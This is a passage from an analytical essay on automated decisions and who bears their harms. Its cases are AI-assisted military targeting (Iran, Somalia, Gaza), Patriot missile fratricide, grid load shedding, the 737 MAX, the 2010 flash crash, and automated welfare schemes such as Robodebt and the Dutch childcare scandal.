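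People have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had the wrong location for its intended target and that the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, software let them do much of that work in several minutes. The pace was also a political decision. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the officials blame that order for shortening the time to finalise targets. A large number of strikes also makes some disasters likely, even if reviewers are very good. With 13,000 targets, a process that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would still get about 13 wrong. The real error rate is unknown because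 no outsider has a full list of the targets.

The Pentagon has not released its official findings, which might settle some of this. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reported that by March a preliminary inquiry had blamed the strike on a targeting mistake based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hegseth announced a full investigation under a general from outside Centcom. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

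According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of finishing it. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic, noted that the causes had still not been given. The claim that people relied too much on AI therefore still rests on anonymous officials.

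### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether targeting software makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars tried to look at a longer record, in Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven's computer vision reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures for the two years on either side:

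| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or hurt | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the average had stayed at 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

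Neither part can be attributed to Maven, because the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), strikes there no longer required near certainty that they would not injure or kill non-combatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

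Looser rules would produce the same pattern without any AI. If officers may strike only when they are at least 95 per cent sure of a target, and their estimates are accurate, at most one strike in 20 will be wrong. If the threshold drops to 80 per cent, they will carry out more strikes, and up to one in five of the additional ones will be wrong. The number of strikes and the deaths per strike will both rise, even though the officers and the pictures they look at haven't changed.

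The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines some 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival would remove much of the effect of the rules. But the numbers would be small, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven may also have contributed to the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

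Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly answers Palantir's claim that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the same figures don't show that Maven increased harm.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role was clearer. In October 2019, during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

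If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly reported a vehicle, but people mistakenly decided it was a threat during a raid, when they had little time. Better detection created another opportunity for such an error.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza has led to the most detailed allegations about how short a human review can be. The Gospel is software that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new AI system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

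Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved it for general use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

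That check would stop an attack on a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not on a man who shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants, and the check would have missed nearly all the men among them.

The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes on a junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. People chose that number, though a machine may have supplied the names, and in terms of the bicycle example they set $C$, the harm of killing civilians, very low. Even a perfectly accurate list of militants would not have protected their families or neighbours.

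The army rejected much of this. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that the army uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It also said that its procedures require an analyst to examine each target independently and an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

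The disagreement over review times is partly about what the 20 seconds cover. If an analyst has already spent an hour on a file, another officer's final look could be short without being careless. The officers who spoke to Abraham said the short look was the only human check. They were describing practice during a few weeks of intense bombing, whereas the army's statement describes the rule, so evidence that the rule exists does not refute them. Logs of how long each file was open and how often reviewers rejected one would largely settle the question.

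In the experiments with Israeli military personnel, participants trusted software less than human analysts and were most wary when many civilians were at risk. Abraham's sources described nearly the opposite. They may be unrepresentative, but they also described constant pressure from superiors for more targets, which the experiments did not reproduce.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries published findings on an older failure of supervised automation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operated Patriot batteries, which track incoming missiles by radar and shoot them down. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

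In each case the software had misclassified a friendly aircraft. It identified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had reason to think it was aimed at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to consult anyone with better information about the airspace.

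According to Scharre's *Army of None*, nobody gave an order to fire on the F/A-18. The software showed an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire. The crew were formally on the loop, but they did not realise that the system would fire without a further command.

In both failures, the Patriot crews believed wrong data, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread accurate data. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

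With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a highly accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it will raise about four false alarms during the war, alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms will be false, even though it classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew who knew only the 99.99 per cent figure would have strong reason to fire whenever it raised an alarm.

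## Automated decisions in power grids, aircraft and markets

Engineers automate parts of power grids, aircraft and stock exchanges because people may react too slowly, which is much the same reason they automated the Patriot. Some of these systems leave people far less time than the minute the Patriot crew in Kuwait had. They determine who bears the harm in an emergency, often before anyone could intervene, although they don't select anyone to kill.

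### Half a second to cut off a district

Under-frequency relays have to act quickly because a grid stores very little energy. Any shortfall in supply draws energy from the spinning generators, which immediately slow down and lower the frequency. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for American grids (NERC), gives the relays' usual delay as half a second after the frequency crosses the threshold, which is hardly enough time for an operator to read it.

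On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire, and a gas power station, an offshore wind farm and many small generators then cut their output at almost the same time. According to the official review, the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), the grid lost at least 2,000 MW and had about 1,000 MW of backup ready. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that Britain's relays cut off 1.1 million customers within 80 seconds of the lightning. The grid's frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the strike, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

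This was the first of nine stages. If the frequency keeps falling, the later stages can disconnect up to 60 per cent of demand in England and Wales.

The first stage cut off two hospitals and Newcastle airport, all of which had backup power. British rules did not require network companies to spare hospitals or any other customers, and the industry had no agreed definition of an "essential service". The companies had some discretion, but the layout of their wires largely determined which customers they could disconnect together. So people had made only part of the moral choice about whom to disconnect, and they had made it years in advance.

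Most of the other failures that day were engineering faults. The wind farm's control software reacted wrongly to the disturbance, and the manufacturer had already scheduled an update for 14 August that would have prevented this. Some trains shut themselves down when the frequency dropped, and engineers had to restart some of those by hand. The relays also seem to have disconnected about 550 MW of small generators along with 900 MW of demand, because cutting off a district also cuts off any generators in it. If those figures are right, the grid gained only about 350 MW.

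A fast automatic response can still be the wrong one. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade that took 24 seconds from the first major loss of generation to the loss of the last ordinary links with France and Morocco. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains that the voltage had risen too high and that generators were disconnecting themselves in response. Operators had equipment that could absorb the excess, but they switched it by hand, and about 42 per cent of it was still unconnected a minute before the collapse. The relays cut off customers, but this could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. An engineer with an hour to think would have seen that this was a different kind of emergency, but the cascade was too fast for that.

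### Who loses power first

No one can deliberate while the grid's frequency is falling, so whoever sets the priorities beforehand makes the moral choice. The outcome then depends heavily on the data, as an invented example shows.

A grid must shed 100 MW of demand for two hours. It can cut off either a residential district or a business district, each using 100 MW. Software picks the one with the smaller economic loss. Each undelivered kilowatt-hour costs \$2 in the residential district, mostly in spoiled food and lost time, and \$10 in the business district. Two hours at 100 MW is 200,000 kilowatt-hours, so the loss would be \$400,000 in the residential district and \$2 million in the business district, and the software cuts off the homes.

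Now suppose that 40 of those homes contain a ventilator, that the business district has none, and that each patient has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a two-hour cut because the backup battery fails. The expected number of deaths is 0.4. If the software's designers count each death as a loss of \$10 million, this adds \$4 million to the cost of cutting off the homes.

| Ventilators in the data | Loss, residential | Loss, business | District cut off |
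|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$0.4 million | \$2 million | Residential |
| 10 of the 40 | \$1.4 million | \$2 million | Residential |
| All 40 | \$4.4 million | \$2 million | Business |

With complete data, any value above \$4 million per death is enough to protect the homes. If there is no data, the software would cut off the homes even if the designers counted each death as a loss of a billion dollars, because it would multiply the billion by zero. Designers who care a great deal about patients may therefore still write software that kills one, whereas in the earlier case of the building with bicycles outside, raising the weight on civilian harm could stop the strike.

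The middle row is perhaps the most realistic. The software's designers can truthfully say that it takes account of ventilators, but three-quarters of the patients never registered.

A human operator looking at the same screen would do no better. An official who sets the priorities before an emergency could improve on them considerably, because there is time to ask hospitals and district nurses who has a ventilator at home. But patients move house, and a list that nobody updates will eventually be out of date, as the American target record for the school at Minab was.

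Minimising the total loss also raises a question of fairness. If an outage always costs less per kilowatt-hour in homes, the software will cut off the same district in every emergency. Many grids rotate the cuts instead, accepting a higher total loss so that the same people don't always lose power. Programmers can write either rule, but someone has to choose between them because better data does not settle which is fairer.

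Real registers give less protection than patients might expect. FERC and NERC explain that Texas counts customers with life-sustaining equipment at home among its critical loads, and that circuits serving critical loads can be exempt from power cuts. But the Public Utility Commission of Texas, in its *PUC Critical Care Form* (2024), tells applicants that critical-care status does not guarantee continuous power and that they must arrange their own backup. The commission's rules also qualify these customers for notice of interruptions, but notice is of little use when a relay acts in half a second.

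A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature proposed, with some exceptions, that utilities exclude any part of their network that supplies such a customer from rolling blackouts. This is an appealing idea, but it may be impractical because utilities usually switch whole circuits and not single homes. Suppose a circuit serves 2,000 homes and one home in 1,000 has a ventilator. The chance that a circuit has none is

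$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14.$$

The utility would have to exempt 86 per cent of such circuits. Texas requires relays on at least 25 per cent of demand, so the remaining 14 per cent would not be enough to protect the grid. Giving each patient a better battery would probably save more lives than any change to the software.

### Texas, February 2021

In the Texas blackouts of 2021, people ordered almost all of the deliberate cuts. During an extreme cold spell, generators across the state froze or ran out of fuel, and at 1.20 a.m. on 15 February the grid's operators told utilities to start cutting off customers. At 1.51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on the generators' protective relays. If the timer had run out, the relays would have automatically disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed.

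The operators kept ordering larger cuts, and the frequency recovered after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. FERC and NERC judge that the operators were right to order the cuts. The frequency barely fell to the level at which the customer relays act, so those relays cut off only about 276 MW, compared with the 10,500 MW the operators had ordered by 2 a.m. People can evidently handle such an emergency if they have minutes rather than seconds to act.

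Distributing the cuts went much worse. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died in the wider cold spell, most of them in ways connected with the outages. Utilities had planned for much smaller cuts and struggled to rotate the outages once the total reached 20,000 MW, because they had to keep critical circuits powered and hold others in reserve for the automatic relays. A family that shared a circuit with a hospital could stay warm while another family froze, though neither an official nor a program had chosen between them.

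The cuts also hit the gas industry, which supplied fuel to many of the power stations. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of critical loads, partly because a site had to notify its utility to be listed. Cutting power to a gas site reduced the fuel supply, which could force another generator to stop and make further cuts necessary. The inquiry found that this contributed to the fall in gas production, but could not determine how much. Frozen equipment at gas wells and power stations mattered more.

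Much of what was missing was engineering and preparation. Generators had also failed in the cold in 2011, and the inquiry that followed had recommended that utilities review which gas sites were critical. Operators using their judgement during the emergency could have made up for some of the missing entries, which no relay could have done. In a neighbouring region, two grid operators contacted gas companies during the emergency and then either kept their sites powered or checked that they had their own generators.

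After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut off power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. The people who did this presumably knew that nursing home residents were vulnerable, so it is hard to say that they lacked sympathy. Sympathy can change who loses power first, but someone still has to lose it, and by then Denton seems to have had few harmless options.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

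Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* links both crashes to MCAS, a program meant to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In each crash, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, a single faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer pull out of the dive.

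The pilots had every reason to overrule the software but lacked the information and time to do so. The congressional inquiry accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots, according to KSL's *US House report*. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond to such a fault within four seconds, Courthouse News reports. But in a Boeing simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", according to CBS News. Boeing recorded this in six internal documents but did not tell the regulator, and the law did not require it to.

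The software would have crashed these aircraft even if it had cared about the passengers. If the only available reading shows the nose dangerously high, pushing it down looks like the way to save everyone aboard. The software lacked a much simpler safeguard, a second sensor to compare with the first. When two sensors disagree, software can't tell which is wrong, but it can stop acting and leave the aircraft to the pilots. The US regulator required input from two sensors before it would let the aircraft fly again.

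The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists this vulnerability to a single sensor among the program's problems, and a Boeing employee had questioned the design during development. The company was under pressure to keep costs down and compete with a new Airbus. The moral failure was therefore a human one, by people working in offices with years to reconsider. Keeping people in charge does not guarantee that they will use the moral judgement that machines lack.

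### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. One cause was a large sale of E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 big American companies. *What Caused Flash Crash* (Drum, 2010) describes how a fund manager used a program to sell about \$4 billion worth of them. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell, each minute, an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

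The rule is based on the assumption that high volume means many people want to buy, which was not true that day. High-speed traders bought the contracts at first, then sold them and traded them back and forth among themselves. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-speed traders then swap contracts until the volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. The selling pushes prices down, the traders sell faster, and the volume rises again.

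At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. Selling then eased, buying increased, and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

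The two US market regulators date the start of the rebound to the pause (SEC and CFTC, 2010). The pause probably helped, since the price rose while the original seller was still selling. But one event is weak evidence, because a safeguard that acts only during a steep fall will often act near the lowest price, and a recovery may follow even if the safeguard has no effect. The pause also did not end the whole crisis, because a second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, began at about the same time.

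The selling program lacked situational judgement. A broker selling by hand would probably have noticed the price collapsing and slowed down or phoned the client. But people had set the program to ignore the price, and people also sell in panics. There is little sign that sympathy or moral intuition would have changed anything, since nobody selling an index contract can see who will lose money.

The five-second pause probably worked by letting buy orders accumulate and interrupting the exchanges between the fast programs, rather than by giving people time to make a considered decision. Five seconds is hardly enough for a trader to understand what is happening. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. A longer pause would give people time to think, but it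 would also prevent anyone who urgently needed to sell from doing so. Pausing is much easier in a market than in an aircraft, which has to keep flying, or a power grid, which has to stay in balance.

### AI in control rooms

The relays, MCAS and the selling program followed fixed rules that people wrote. They are good evidence about fast automation but poor evidence about AI, because a trained model can fail in ways that nobody specified. ENTSO-E did not identify AI as a cause of the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

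AI is nevertheless entering these systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from seven countries, covers the computers that control physical equipment. It describes established and potential uses at different levels of a plant or network:

- **Local controllers:** some run small trained models that detect faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.
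- **Supervisory systems:** models watch for early signs of trouble, predict when a machine will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators.
- **Business networks:** language models and AI agents mostly work here, on office tasks and on data copied out of the control system.

Suppliers are also building models into their devices, including some that predict how a grid's frequency will move.

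The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They are particularly wary of AI that changes how a process runs, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They recommend adding points at which a person must step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's. They also want every AI function to have a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since these models can invent plausible but false information. The advice is voluntary, unlike the duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act.

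Much of this advice would have helped in the older cases. MCAS, for example, needed a second sensor. The agencies also tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with its real ones, which the Patriot crews could not do. They warn that people who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They therefore recommend training staff to check its output against other instruments and even their own senses.

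The advice is harder to apply to the fastest decisions. When grid frequency is falling, a person can't approve a disconnection that must happen in half a second, and the agencies point out that AI may also be too slow for some control tasks. For shedding load, a simple relay with carefully chosen settings is probably still better than AI. People can control it by approving the settings, testing them and reviewing them after each emergency.

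The agencies also give narrower reasons for involving people than those given in the debate about weapons. They expect operators to supply context, catch errors and keep their skills, which amounts to situational judgement and good engineering practice. They do not list sympathy or moral intuition among their reasons.

There is little evidence that AI has caused moral failures in infrastructure. The CISA guidance describes risks and illustrates them with a fictional generator, so it can't show how often AI has harmed people or whether AI distributes harm less fairly than human operators do. To test fairness, a utility could give its operators and an AI system the same simulated shortages, with ventilators in some districts and only indirect signs of them in the data, and compare whom each cut off. The AI system might do well if it could combine clues such as deliveries of medical supplies,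 provided that patients had agreed to let the utility use this information.

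## Automated government and the loss of official discretion

Governments mostly automate decisions about benefits and fines to save money or to treat everyone alike. They can't justify this by urgency, because a welfare office usually has weeks to decide, while a relay has to act within half a second. When they automate, they give up some discretion, which is an official's freedom to decide whether and how a rule applies to a particular case.

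### Where the discretion goes

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because no rulebook covers every situation they meet and they never have time to apply all of it. A caseworker can work around a rule or challenge it only because she sees the case. She can accept a late form from someone who was in hospital, leave a file at the bottom of the pile until a missing payslip turns up, or tell her manager that the rule is producing nonsense.

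Officials don't always use their discretion kindly. Lipsky also described officials who rationed their help and favoured some clients over others. In the American South before 1965, voter registrars used their freedom in setting and marking literacy tests to turn away Black citizens. A program that gave everyone the same test and marked it the same way would have been fairer.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers had changed officials' discretion in large public agencies. At first an official met the client and decided. Later the official typed the client's details into a form, and the software limited the possible answers. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the computer decides routine cases by itself, as it already did for Dutch student grants and traffic fines. A police officer who stops a speeding car can let off a driver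 who is taking a child to hospital, but a speed camera triggers a fine, and no official learns the reason for speeding unless the driver appeals.

By their account, the key people are now the system analysts and software designers, who decide such things as what counts as income and how long someone has to reply to a letter. They make these decisions in advance for people they will never meet, as do the engineers who choose which districts a relay will cut off. A designer who misreads a rule harms everyone it covers, while a caseworker who misreads it harms the people on her own list, and a colleague at the next desk may read it correctly.

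The officials who remain after automation do not always become more rigid. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) used a survey of 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation made them feel they had less discretion. Automation was associated with a more legalistic style of enforcement, but also with more accommodation of the people being inspected. This finding may not extend to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which largely removed the contact with people that inspectors still have.

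### Robodebt

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since 2010. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

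An invented case shows what could go wrong. A student receives \$500 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and earns nothing. She then finishes her course, comes off benefits and earns \$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or \$26,000 in total. Spread over the whole year, that is \$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above \$150. The scheme would conclude that the agency had overpaid her in each of the first 13 fortnights, and that she owed, in dollars,

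$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 150) = 5525.$$

She owes nothing, because she had no income while she was claiming. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, explains on the blog Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't have steady pay. Students are particularly at risk of wrong estimates because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

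Staff had previously treated a mismatch between the two sets of records as a reason to investigate, and they could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the recipient, as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains. Someone who could not produce payslips from several years earlier might receive a debt. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but would also have had a file showing that the student earned nothing until she left benefits. The scheme saved money by not spending staff time on checking such files.

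Under the robodebt scheme, the government raised \$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, roughly \$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its report, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

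People had many chances to stop the scheme, though. In early 2015 the social policy department warned the payments department that the plan might need a change in the law. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this. The commission found that the proposal later sent to Cabinet was misleading and did not disclose the intended use of averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. In 2020 it cancelled the debts based on averaging.

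Tribunals also ruled against averaging many times, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. A tribunal could correct the debt of a person who appealed, but the program went on sending letters to everyone else. This is a serious weakness when a government lets software decide first and gives people a hearing afterwards, because the program will repeat the error until somebody changes it.

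The commission saw a failure of attitude as well as of law. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces a passage in which the commission contrasts recognising that many citizens will need help at some time in their lives with treating recipients as a cost to the budget. A minister or senior official with the second attitude may have normal sympathies and still approve such a scheme, because no recipient is present when the decision is made.

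The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes several recommendations that would restore some contact between a program's designers and individual cases. Senior staff should spend time in front-line jobs, and managers should consult front-line workers while designing a program and respond to their feedback. A marker on someone's file showing that they are vulnerable should never expire automatically, and staff should speak to the person before removing it. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit its algorithms, and that it make them available to independent experts, who could have found the fault in Robodebt from a single student's payslips.

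### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people who claimed childcare benefits as deliberate fraudsters, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). An algorithm mainly influenced whom officials investigated. The ruinous sums that claimants were told to repay resulted from the law and from how officials and judges applied it, though commentators often call the case an algorithm scandal.

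The tax authority used a model to score claims for risk, and officials examined high-scoring claims without knowing why the scores were high. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality also counted as a risk factor. Families with a foreign background were therefore more likely to be investigated, even if they made no more mistakes than others.

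The score did not affect what happened next. From 2012, the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Many had to repay the whole allowance. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays 90 per cent, and the parents can prove they paid only €800 of their €1,000 share. Their proven costs of €9,800 would entitle them to €8,820 of the €9,000 they received. Under a proportionate rule, they would repay the €180 difference, but the all-or-nothing rule required them to repay €9,000, 50 times as much.

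Even a perfectly accurate and unbiased model would have flagged this family, because their paperwork was wrong. Under the proportionate rule, a biased model would still have discriminated, but most of its victims would have owed small amounts. Some of the worst cases didn't depend on the model. Anti-fraud teams that suspected particular childcare agencies stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents who used them, without first checking what each parent had done.

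*Blind voor mens en recht*, the 2024 report of the Dutch lower house's parliamentary inquiry, spreads the blame widely. It concludes that bad choices in designing and applying legislation laid the foundation for much of the misery, and that the state treated people who made small mistakes as frauds. DutchNews adds that politicians and the press had created hype about fraud. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Judges have plenty of discretion and time, and they meet the people concerned, so the case is some evidence against the idea that human contact softens a harsh rule.

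Computers contributed in a less obvious way. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help completing forms. A clerk at a counter might have noticed the missing €200 before it became a debt of €9,000.

### Albania's AI minister

In both scandals, ministers and officials were at least formally in charge. Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), it would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

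There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a public contract. The Uruguayan newspaper El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that in September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been finished. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the broadcaster DW that no public evidence shows Diella makes decisions autonomously. In November, 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* described its current work as mainly helping citizens with official documents.

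The question of who is responsible for Diella, Albania's virtual minister, reached the country's Constitutional Court when 39 opposition members of parliament asked it to strike down the decrees behind the appointment. One decree had made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for its functioning. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella is a tool for processing data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. The court also held that responsibility always stays with the official or body to which the law gives the power, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. Two judges dissented and would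 have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

This is a sensible rule, but it settles only who is liable. If an official signs 200 awards a week on Diella's advice, the court's ruling makes the official answerable but doesn't give them time to read the bids. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for other parts of procurement. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he says losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand. That could help a great deal, since they have the motive and the knowledge to find mistakes.

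Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella, and accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports. Diella's own development is not among the suspect contracts, and nobody has shown that anyone used the system for fraud. But although Diella can't take bribes, an official could still rig a tender by writing a specification that only a friend's company can meet. Diella could apply the specification impartially and the friend would win.

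AI systems have also begun to advise leaders without any such title. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Neither case shows how often the advice changed a decision. A leader can ignore a chatbot more easily than a targeting officer can ignore a queue of recommendations, but people outside the room may not know what the leader asked.

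### When soldiers and officials refuse

Automating government offices also makes a ruler less dependent on people to carry out orders. A ruler who wants to jail opponents or cancel an election has always needed thousands of people to cooperate, and those people can refuse, delay or stay at home. Individual soldiers have sometimes spared people they could have killed, and refusal on a large scale can bring down a government.

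On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and party militiamen. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. Local leaders failed to get a clear instruction from Berlin in time and pulled their forces back, and Berlin approved the decision by telephone afterwards. The local leaders had some freedom to decide, and they chose not to start a massacre, partly because the crowd was so large.

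In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, officers of the KGB's special forces balked at the assault, and the coup collapsed within three days. The participants, like those aboard the submarine B-59, had good reasons to embellish their accounts later, but the assault never came even though the plotters had enough weapons for it.

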